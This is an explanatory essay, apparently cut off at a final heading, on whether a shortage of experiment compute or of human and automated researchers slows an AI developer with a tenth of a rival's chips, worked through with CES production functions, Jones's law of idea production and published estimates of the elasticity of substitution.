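# Researchers or experiments: what slows AI developers that have less compute

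## What a developer with few chips lacks

Companies that develop large AI models compete partly on their algorithms, which determine how much capability they get from a given amount of computing power, or compute. Research into better algorithms requires both cognitive labour and compute. The cognitive labour includes thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results. People did all of this until recently, but AI systems now do a growing share. The compute comes from specialised chips, which researchers use to test their ideas by training trial models.

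A developer with fewer chips than its rival can run fewer experiments. As AI systems take over research work, it will also have fewer researchers, because those systems run on chips too. Suppose a follower has a tenth as much compute as the leader, the developer with the most. Which shortage slows the follower's research more depends on how well researchers and experiments can substitute for each other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, but nobody yet has a good estimate of it for AI research.

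Real gaps in compute between developers can be smaller or larger than tenfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It puts SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, at 615,000, a little over a third as many. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at $5 billion in 2024. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods that ended in 2025, about one thirty-fifth and one twenty-third as much.

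### What the chips do

Developers use their chips mainly for final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Experiments come before it and include trial runs at various scales and the training of models that are never released. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

Final training runs get most of the public attention, but Denain and Wu estimate that they took only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest covers synthetic data (training material that other models generate) as well as experiments. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments' share of actual calculation is probably lower than their share of spending.

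Automation changes what the third use is for. Once an AI system can do a human researcher's job, the chips that run it are in effect research staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this as

L = H + A·K / c

where L is total cognitive labour, H the number of human researchers, K the inference compute that the company assigns to research, and c the compute that one automated researcher needs at the starting level of technology. A stands for the quality of the company's algorithms. It appears here because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies.

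Suppose that a leader and a follower each employ 1,000 human researchers, so that the follower is short only of experiments. Then both acquire the same automated researcher, and the leader has enough chips to run 100,000 copies while the follower can run 10,000. Counting each copy as one researcher, the leader now has 101,000 and the follower has 11,000, about 11% as many. The follower could previously match the leader's labour by recruiting, but it would now have to hire another 90,000 people to do so.

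It is hard to tell from outside how far real companies have moved in this direction. The best recent disclosure is Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. That sum includes the cost of running Claude as a research assistant, but the filing does not list it separately. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.

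A developer with more automated researchers than it can supply with experiments can also run fewer of them and use the freed chips for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, has the leading company use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, or 3.5 to 7 chips on experiments for every chip running a researcher. These figures are guesses about the future. A developer with less compute has to divide a smaller total between the same two uses.

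### From research effort to better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues combine labour and experiments into a single quantity, research effort (R), and ask how fast a given amount of it improves the algorithms. They measure the improvement as algorithmic efficiency (A), the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If last year's model took 100 units of compute and an equally good one takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. By one measure in their paper, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

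The law that connects the two comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In the version that Whitfill and Wu use, it reads

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how present efficiency affects further discovery. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as the field advances. For example, with φ at 0.5 and research effort constant, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the percentage rate of progress. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many people work at once and duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

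Cunningham and colleagues report that φ has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that steady progress has required ever more research. It is less certain whether the law holds for AI research under automation. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote it for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. The law contains no hard limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that a huge, sudden increase in researchers would produce huge progress almost at once, though in practice they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

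This law leaves out two things that matter to a follower. First, a model's capability depends on the compute in its final training run as well as on the algorithms, so a follower with equally good algorithms would still release a weaker model. Second, a follower can skip experiments that the leader had to run, by reading the leader's publications, training on the output of its models, or simply learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the spending of the three companies they studied. If followers skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research budget, which fits MiniMax but does not clearly fit Z.ai.

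### How far one input can replace the other

A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh driver. He can help with loading or drive a van at night when it would otherwise be idle, but he cannot deliver parcels nearly as fast on foot. Economists call such inputs complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. Inputs that can replace each other are called substitutes.

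The usual formula for the whole range between these extremes is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced it in 1961 for labour and capital, as *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) recounts. With experiments (E) in the place of capital, it is

R = [α·E^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E and L are relative to a reference mix, such as the one a developer has today, so R = 1 when E = L = 1. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the values of the other parameters.

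The substitution parameter ρ (rho) governs how well the inputs replace each other. Many papers state the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which has a direct meaning in terms of prices. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to experiments, a developer that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of experiments to researchers by σ per cent. The two convert by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or ρ = 1 − 1/σ. An elasticity of 0.7, for example, is a ρ of about −0.43. (Some authors define ρ with the opposite sign, *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* among them, so a positive ρ there means complements.)

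When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and research effort equals whichever of the two is scarcer. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = E^α · L^(1−α), in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and in the limit of perfect substitutes, research effort is a weighted sum of the two. The table also includes an intermediate case, σ = 0.5. Its figures are calculated from the formula with α = 0.5, not taken from any of the studies.

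| Case | σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour, same experiments | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour | Gain from 1% more experiments, once labour is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 0 | −∞ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00% |
| Fairly strong complements | 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.91% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 0.50% |
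| Perfect substitutes | ∞ | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit | 0.09% |

The column for unlimited labour shows the ceiling that most of the argument is about. When ρ is negative, a developer with a fixed amount of experiments can't raise its research effort above a certain level, however much labour it adds. As labour grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks to zero and research effort approaches α^(1/ρ) · E, so the ceiling is proportional to experiments. At ρ = 0 the ceiling disappears. When ρ is positive, labour and experiments are substitutes, and the formula gives a positive research effort even with no experiments. Taken literally, that is hard to believe of a field as empirical as this one, but the formula might still describe moderate changes well enough.

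The compute share, α, is the weight of experiments: at the reference mix, 1% more experiments raises research effort by α%. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes 0.5. Ho and Whitfill estimate about 0.67 from what laboratories spend, having guessed that between 59% and 75% of research money goes on compute. Inferring α from spending assumes that firms spend sensibly. If a company spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so the company would shift its budget unless the extra compute also brought twice the benefit. With α at two-thirds and a Cobb-Douglas function, ten times the experiments multiplies research effort by 4.6, while ten times the labour multiplies it by only 2.2.

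So α can shift the answer towards experiments even where there is no ceiling. But σ, not α, determines how much the shortage slows a developer that is far from its usual mix.

The CES formula may not describe AI research well. It keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same at every mix of inputs. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* argues that this fails for energy technologies, where replacing one with another tends to get easier as the replacement proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right function for AI research, because it depends on how much intelligence adds to research and how AI systems differ from people. It is also unclear what to count as E. Whitfill and Wu try both raw experiment compute and the number of near-frontier experiments, those whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training run, and the choice changes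 their result. The literature still commonly uses CES, which at least lets researchers state their disagreements precisely as different values of σ.

### Chips, staff or better models

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines what would help a follower most. Ignoring automation, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute has ten times as much labour per experiment. This matches the last column of the table if the leader's mix is the reference. With σ at 0.5, 1% more experiments would raise the follower's research effort by 0.91%, and 1% more staff would raise it by 0.09%. The follower would therefore need more chips, and hiring would be nearly pointless, as would a better model that only provided more or cheaper automated researchers. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, the two percentages would swap, and hiring or a better model could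 make up for much of the shortage of chips.

The same number matters for how secure the leader's position is. Whitfill and Wu quote an essay on export controls by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which he writes that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help build better ones. Ho and Whitfill also expect that rapid self-improvement, if it happens, could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries.

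However, most of the debate about σ has been about whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* considers this unlikely because experiments would run short. Forethought answers that the shortage may not be felt until late in the process. Both consider a single developer whose experiment compute stays constant while its labour multiplies. Two rivals differ in the experiments they can run and in the chips available to run AI researchers, but may not differ in human staff. Neither publication works out how fast a company with a tenth of the compute would move, and their conclusions about one developer cannot simply be applied to two. The formula can still be used, with a separate calculation for each company.

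## How far a tenth of the compute slows research

Suppose two developers employ the same number of human researchers, but the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips. Both divide their chips between uses in the same proportions, so the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute for experiments. The CES formula takes the leader's position before automation as its reference mix, so E = 1 and L = 1 for the leader, and E = 0.1 and L = 1 for the follower. E measures raw experiment compute, regardless of the size of the experiments, and one unit of L is the whole human staff of either company. The compute share α is 0.5.

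Except where a study is named, the figures below are calculated from the formula and are not published estimates. The calculations use five values of the substitution parameter ρ. Two of them, −0.2 and 0, are the ends of the range Forethought thinks most likely. Epoch AI has illustrated its case with a third, −0.4, which comes from American manufacturing. The fourth, 0.61, is converted from one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates and would make the inputs good substitutes. The fifth, −1, represents strong complements.

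### Equal staff, unequal chips

Before automation, only the experiments differ. At ρ = −0.4 the follower's research effort is

R = [0.5 · 0.1^(−0.4) + 0.5 · 1^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = [0.5 · 2.51 + 0.5]^(−2.5) = 0.24

The leader's effort is 1, so the follower works at 24% of the leader's pace and needs about four years to match one year of the leader's effort. The same calculation gives 46% at ρ = 0.61, 32% at ρ = 0, 28% at ρ = −0.2 and 18% at ρ = −1.

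In all five cases the follower works at more than 10% of the leader's pace, because its staff is as large as the leader's. Its researchers have ten times as long to think about each experiment, so they can choose more carefully what to test and learn more from each result. How much this helps depends on ρ. If researchers and compute were perfect complements, the extra thinking would not help, and the follower would work at 10% of the leader's pace.

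The size of the leader's staff also limits what it gets from its chips. The formula treats staff and experiments alike, so holding either fixed limits the value of adding more of the other. At ρ = −0.4, a leader with unlimited chips but no more people could raise its effort only 5.7-fold.

### When the researchers run on chips too

Now both companies acquire the same automated researcher. The leader has enough chips to add 1,000 times the labour of its human staff. The follower has a tenth of the chips, so it adds 100 times. Including the human staff, total labour is 1,001 for the leader and 101 for the follower.

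These numbers are large but close to those forecasters use. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that matches the best human researcher and is also fast and cheap. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 copies for each of its human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as a human. That is 900 times the labour of the staff, before allowing for the copies' greater skill. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at AI companies about the same 900-fold increase. A follower with an equal staff and a tenth of the compute could run only three copies for each human researcher, so its labour would grow about 90-fold.

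After automation, the follower works at about 10% of the leader's pace, whatever the value of ρ. To see why, multiply both inputs by the same factor k:

[α·(kE)^ρ + (1 − α)·(kL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = [k^ρ · (α·E^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)]^(1/ρ) = k·R

Both terms contain k^ρ, so it factors out of the inner bracket, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives k. (At ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, k^α · k^(1−α) is also k.) Cutting both inputs to a tenth therefore cuts research effort to a tenth, whatever the values of α and ρ. Economists call this property constant returns to scale. The follower's result is very slightly above 10% because 101 is slightly more than a tenth of 1,001.

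Human researchers now make up only 1% of the follower's labour and 0.1% of the leader's, so the follower no longer benefits from having as many of them as the leader.

| ρ (σ) | Follower's effort relative to the leader's, before | Leader's research speed-up | Follower's research speed-up | Follower's effort relative to the leader's, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (2.6) | 0.46 | 329 | 72 | 0.10 |
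| 0 (1) | 0.32 | 32 | 10 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 0.28 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 0.24 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| −1 (0.5) | 0.18 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Each speed-up is measured against the company's own past pace. Both companies speed up in every row, but the leader always speeds up more. The follower's relative position worsens most when researchers are good substitutes for experiments. At ρ = 0.61 it falls from 46% of the leader's pace to 10%, while at ρ = −1 it falls from 18% to 10%. An equal staff makes up for more of the missing chips when substitution is easy, so the follower loses more when labour starts to depend on chips.

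ρ still matters to the follower. At ρ = 0, its effort after automation is 3.2 times the leader's old effort. At −0.2 it is about equal to the leader's old effort, and at −0.4 it is only half. A government worried about what the follower can build by a certain date would care a great deal about these differences, even though the follower is equally far behind in relative terms in all three cases.

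Kokotajlo and Lifland use the AI R&D progress multiplier, a measure much like the research speed-up. It is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. They forecast a multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, based mostly on surveys of AI researchers. If labour increases a thousandfold, the formula gives the leader a speed-up of 25 when ρ is about −0.04, and the follower a speed-up of about 8. A multiplier forecast for a leading company therefore doesn't apply unchanged to a rival with the same staff and AI but fewer chips.

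The follower loses most of the benefit of its staff long before labour has grown a thousandfold. Suppose the chips add labour equal to ten times the human staff at the leader and equal to the human staff at the follower. Counting each developer's human staff as 1, the leader then has 11 units of labour and the follower has 2. The follower's relative effort is then 17% at ρ = 0.61, 13% at ρ = 0 and 12% at ρ = −0.4.

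### Which shortage costs the follower more

After automation, the follower is short of both researchers and experiments. We can compare the two shortages by removing one at a time. The first change raises the follower's labour from 101 to 1,001 and keeps its experiments at 0.1, as would happen if it found a way to run ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips. The second keeps its labour at 101 and raises its experiments from 0.1 to 1. The table shows how much each change multiplies the follower's research effort.

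| ρ | Researchers at the leader's level | Experiments at the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.4 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

So the shortage of experiments slows the follower more if ρ is negative, and the shortage of researchers slows it more if ρ is positive. At ρ = 0 they cost it the same. (The small difference in that row arises because the follower's labour rises 9.9-fold rather than tenfold, its human staff being as large as the leader's already.)

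Whether more researchers or more experiments would help the follower more depends heavily on small changes in ρ around zero. At ρ = −0.2, more experiments help almost four times as much as more researchers do. At ρ = 0.2, more researchers would multiply the follower's effort by 6.8, and more experiments by only 1.7. These values of ρ correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0.83 and 1.25, so an estimate for AI research would have to be fairly precise to show which case applies.

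Small differences in ρ have large effects because automation takes both companies so far from the reference mix. The follower now has about 1,000 times as much labour per experiment as the leader had before automation. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more experiments would raise the follower's effort by 0.94%, and 1% more researchers would raise it by 0.06%. At −0.2, the figures are 0.80% and 0.20%. At 0.61, they are 0.01% and 0.99%, because under the formula such a large research staff then hardly needs experiments.

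In some of these cases, the follower could match the automated leader by adding researchers alone. At ρ = 0.61 it would need 1,019 units of labour, slightly more than the leader has. At ρ = 0 it would need about 10,000, ten times what the leader has. At ρ = −0.2 no amount of labour would be enough.

### The limit to what researchers can do

When ρ is negative, the labour term in the formula shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so research effort can't rise above α^(1/ρ) · E. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, α^(1/ρ) is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. The leader therefore can't exceed 5.7 times its old effort, however many automated researchers it runs. The follower has a tenth of the experiments, so its ceiling is 0.57 times the leader's old effort.

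Forethought tabulated this ceiling, which it called "max speed", for one developer. The next table uses several of the same values of ρ and adds the follower. Efforts are relative to the leader's effort before automation. The last column shows how much labour the follower needs to get halfway to its ceiling, in multiples of its human staff.

| ρ | Leader's ceiling | Follower's ceiling | Labour that brings the follower halfway to its ceiling |
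|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.2 | 1,400 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 10 | 250,000 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 102 | 28 billion |

At ρ = −0.4, the follower's 101 units of labour have already taken it to 86% of its ceiling. Further improvements in its automated researchers would be almost useless unless those improvements also reduced the compute that experiments need. At −0.2, it has reached only a third of its ceiling and could still gain a lot from more labour. At −0.1, there is a ceiling in theory, but no company will come near it.

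At ρ = −0.30 (an elasticity of 0.77), the ceiling for a follower with a tenth of the chips equals the pace the leader managed with human researchers alone. If ρ is lower, the follower can't reach that pace. It can match the automated leader in the example only if ρ is above about −0.14.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more detailed simulation, shows the same pattern. It represents coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate and learning from the results. In the model, as coding becomes more automated, automating it further helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. The CES example counts better judgement only as more labour, so it may understate what a follower with few experiments could gain from very good automated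 researchers.

### What changes the result

The compute share, α, does not affect the 10% that follows automation, but it does affect the rest of the example. If α were about two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, instead of a half, the follower at ρ = 0 would start with 22% of the leader's effort rather than 32%. After automation, the two shortages would slow it equally at a ρ of about 0.10 instead of 0, so experiments would be the more serious shortage over a wider range of ρ. The ceiling is especially sensitive to α because of the exponent 1/ρ. At ρ = −0.2 the exponent is −5, and the higher α lowers the follower's ceiling from 3.2 to 0.76 times the leader's old pace, so the follower could never reach that pace.

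*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress (α = 1 in the formula). The follower would then work at 10% of the leader's pace both before and after automation, and automated researchers would not speed up either company. The paper argues that the assumption is plausible but also adopts it for simplicity, so the assumption is not evidence that labour has no effect.

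What an α of 0.5 implies also depends on the mix of researchers and experiments to which it applies. The example assumes that the two matter equally at the leader before automation. They could instead matter equally at the follower, which has ten times as many researchers per experiment as the leader. At ρ = −0.4, this is the same as setting α to 0.28 at the leader's mix. The follower would then start at 41% of the leader's effort instead of 24%, and its ceiling would be 2.3 times the leader's old pace instead of 0.57 times. Whether a follower with unlimited researchers could exceed the leader's old pace therefore depends partly on which company's staff and chips are better balanced today.

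Companies might also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the researchers behind the AI Futures Model, expects projects with vast amounts of labour to do this. The model does not include such a switch, so he allows for it separately in his forecast. Lowering α is a crude way to represent it here. With α at one-third and ρ at −0.4, the follower's ceiling rises to 1.6. But the leader could make the same switch, which would leave the follower at a tenth of the leader's effort.

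#### More people at the follower

If the follower had a tenth of the leader's staff as well as a tenth of its chips, it would work at 10% of the leader's pace from the start. With four times the leader's staff, it would start at 63% of the leader's pace if ρ = 0 and 34% if ρ = −0.4. If ρ = 0.61, it would start ahead, with 1.5 times the leader's effort. Automation removes nearly all of the benefit of the larger staff, since the follower would then have 104 units of labour, compared with 101 if its staff were the same size as the leader's.

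AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* compares the United States and China in this way. It assumes for the sake of argument that China has two to four times as much research talent, and concludes that this would barely offset an American lead in compute. Its argument is that even a thousandfold increase in talent, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times faster.

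The example supports that conclusion for a future in which AI systems do most of the research, but gives it less support when people still do the work. With α = 0.5, a formula that turns a thousandfold increase in labour into a 25-fold speed-up also turns a fourfold increase into a twofold speed-up. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute and four times its staff would work at 86% of the leader's pace, compared with 44% if the staffs were equal. Talent matters less when the compute share is higher. AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If that ratio is a fair guide to α, four times the staff would raise effort by only 22% at ρ = 0.

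The same essay shows why national totals can be misleading. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. But the American chips are spread across many companies. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's chips into a single project, while the largest American project has 15–20%. With constant returns and full automation, a follower with that many chips would work at 50–67% of the leader's pace, rather than the 20% implied by the national totals. Pooling chips would help such a follower far more than a large advantage in human talent.

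#### A different use of the same chips

The follower could move chips between AI researchers and experiments. How much this would help depends on how many chips each uses. AI 2027's guess was 3.5 to 7 chips on experiments for every chip that runs researchers. If the ratio is about five, increasing the follower's experiments tenfold takes five times as many extra chips as increasing its researchers tenfold.

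The best use of an additional chip depends on ρ. At ρ = −0.4, using the chip for experiments would raise the follower's effort about three times as much as using it to run researchers. At ρ = −0.2, running researchers would raise effort slightly more, but only because they need so few chips. The shortage of experiments still slows the follower more than the shortage of researchers does.

Dividing its existing chips differently does little to help the follower catch up. At ρ = −0.4, its best division is about 11 chips on experiments for each chip running researchers, which raises its effort by only 4%. At ρ = 0, an equal division is best and would raise its effort by 34%, but the leader would gain just as much from the same change, because with constant returns and almost no contribution from people, the best division doesn't depend on a company's size.

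The follower gains on the leader only if the leader uses its chips less well or needs them for something else. If the leader set aside half its research chips to serve customers and the follower set aside none, the gap would shrink from tenfold to fivefold, and the follower would work at 20% of the leader's pace. The number of chips a company owns is therefore a poor measure of how fast its research can go.

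#### Diminishing returns and copied models

The 10% figure depends on constant returns to scale, which Whitfill and Wu assume in their model rather than estimate. They use the exponent λ in Jones's law to allow for diminishing returns to parallel work. If λ is 0.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effort and equally good algorithms improves them at 32% of the leader's rate.

*Modeling a Constant-Compute Automated AI R&D Process* stresses another limitation. A CES function describes only how one period's inputs combine into that period's output. The economist Peter Pedroni, whom the post quotes, considers the function inappropriate for this problem altogether. The 10% is therefore a comparison at one moment between companies with equally good algorithms, and the gap between them could grow or shrink afterwards.

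Stealing the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would not raise the follower above 10%. Both companies in the example already have the same automated researcher, and the follower would still have only a tenth of the chips to run it.

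## The case that experiments are the binding limit

Several people who study AI research expect ρ to be well below zero. If they are right, a developer with few experiments will make slow progress however many researchers it has. They start from the premise that machine learning is an empirical field, where reasoning alone rarely shows whether a change to a model's training will improve the model. Someone has to train a model with the change and see what happens, which takes chips.

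Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, describes a lucky find in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), from his newsletter Interconnects. While working on a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic examples of instruction-following also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. A larger team would have had more ideas for datasets, but it would still have had to train models on them to discover which ones had such effects. In a guest post for Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

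Good researchers can save compute by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Sceptics reply that these savings run out, according to Forethought, which argues against this view. After that, the developer's speed depends on its chips. Its progress will also slow, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited researchers could not keep up a constant pace.

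### Waiting for results

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, to illustrate part of the problem. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a task that can be divided among them, so the rest limits the total gain.

Suppose a research project takes the leader ten weeks, with five spent thinking and coding and five spent waiting for experiments to run. Unlimited researchers could cut the thinking and coding to almost nothing, but the project would still take five weeks. A follower with a tenth of the chips needs 50 weeks for the same experiments and 55 weeks in all. Unlimited researchers would save it only five weeks.

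This example, which is not Lambert's, follows the CES formula with ρ = −1 and α = 0.5. The follower takes 55 weeks and the leader ten, which gives the 18% in the earlier table. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore describes a developer that alternates between thinking and experimenting and always runs the same experiments. If its staff work on other projects while they wait, the scarcer input alone sets the pace and the elasticity is closer to 0. If they use the time to design experiments that need less compute, the elasticity is higher. Much of the disagreement about σ is about how much compute they could save this way.

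Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with the time needed to run experiments. He argues that copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions, and that a person who gets a lot out of three or four AI agents could rarely find useful work for 300. A follower may be able to recruit a few exceptional people, but would find it much harder to get ten times as many chips.

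### An elasticity borrowed from factories

In early 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much the need for experiments limits progress. Its earlier work had suggested that if researchers were the only input, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips would be about as likely as not. But Epoch thinks that research also needs data from experiments, and that researchers and this data are probably complements. In that case, any acceleration lasts only until the developer needs more chips. AI could help produce those too, but only once the semiconductor industry and its suppliers used it widely.

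Epoch knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it looked at other parts of the economy. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch concluded that an elasticity that low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

It did not publish the calculation, and Forethought was unsure where the tenfold figure came from. Combining the ceiling with Jones's law gives a similar result. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which limits the leader's research effort to 5.7 times its starting level. Each gain in efficiency also makes the next one harder to find, by an amount that depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* quotes an estimate of 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI. With that value, efficiency has to rise only 5.2-fold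 (5.7 to the power 0.95) before the percentage rate of progress falls back to its starting level.

The same calculation gives a shorter acceleration for the follower with equal staff and a tenth of the chips. Its effort can rise only 2.3-fold, from 24% of the leader's old pace to 57%. Its progress would return to its original rate after a 2.2-fold improvement in efficiency.

#### What the factory study measured

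Epoch took the figure of 0.7 from a working paper, Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014). The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Both draw on the US census of manufacturing, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each census year.

The method relies on wages varying much more across the United States than the cost of machinery does. If a plant couldn't replace any workers with machines, a 1% higher wage would raise the ratio of its labour costs to its capital costs by 1%. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the plant would replace just enough workers to leave that ratio unchanged. Oberfield and Raval report that the ratio rises by 0.5–0.7%, which implies an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant.

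High wages might also reflect more skilled workers or different technology, which would distort the comparison. But the results were similar when the comparison was limited to wage differences traceable to causes such as local climate, which affects wages because people will work for less in pleasant places.

The elasticity is higher for the whole sector than for a single plant because, when wages rise, plants that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers and gain market share. This shift accounts for about a third of the substitution in the sector.

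Epoch's 0.7 is at the top of the published range. At the bottom, 0.5, unlimited researchers could only double the leader's research effort. The range for a single plant, 0.3 to 0.5, might be a better comparison, because an AI developer is one organisation, not an industry whose customers can switch between suppliers. In that range, unlimited researchers could raise research effort to only 1.3 to 2 times its starting level. However, a developer can shift effort from projects that need many experiments to projects that need few, which is a little like customers switching between plants.

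Other features of the study point to a higher elasticity for AI research. The estimate covers only the technologies that existed when the census was taken, and Oberfield and Raval show that allowing for new ones would move the estimate closer to 1. A developer with a huge number of automated researchers would use some of them to look for research methods that need fewer chips.

The study captures long-run behaviour, because places with high wages in 1990 mostly still had them in 2000, and plants had years to adjust. But wage differences between American towns are weak evidence of what happens when labour increases a thousandfold and capital stays the same. The formula can still be applied to that case, but the result would be an extrapolation beyond the evidence.

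### Whether research resembles a factory

Forethought objects that factories are a poor guide to AI research, because AI researchers can test an idea on a smaller model or improve every layer of the software their experiments use. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small-scale experiment, and its managers would gain much less from optimising each step.

Epoch replies that complementarity is common across the economy, so anyone who thinks AI research is an exception needs a reason. Forethought itself reports hearing that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. Oberfield and Raval list several studies of labour and capital that found elasticities between 0.5 and 0.9, but also two exceptions, one that found 1.25 and another that found 1.3 to 1.6.

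*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) studies American research and development from 1968 to 2019. It treats patent applications as the output and research staff and research capital as the inputs, with capital ranging from ordinary computing facilities to giant telescopes. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between staff and capital of 0.7 to 0.8, close to the figure for factories.

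Growiec and colleagues' data also suggest why research can seem to become less productive. The number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year, research capital by 3.4% and patent applications by 3.2%. They conclude that finding ideas took better equipment, and that the supply of effective equipment lagged behind that of researchers. In their view, ideas as such did not get harder to find. They recommend more investment in equipment and doubt that hiring more staff would solve the problem. An AI developer that is short of experiments would be in much the same position.

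This is the best answer to the factory objection, but the method is weaker than Oberfield and Raval's. It uses national totals over time, and Oberfield and Raval point out that researchers cannot estimate an elasticity from such data without making assumptions about how technology changed. Similar estimates for the economy as a whole vary widely. Patent applications are also an imperfect measure of ideas, although Growiec and colleagues got broadly similar results with breakthrough patents and with productivity growth. The estimate for research is therefore less certain than the one for factories, although it is more relevant.

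In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the chips and unlimited researchers could match the leader's old pace only if the elasticity were above 0.77. Knowing that the elasticity for AI research is between 0.7 and 0.8 would therefore not be enough to tell whether the follower could do so.

### The record of AI research so far

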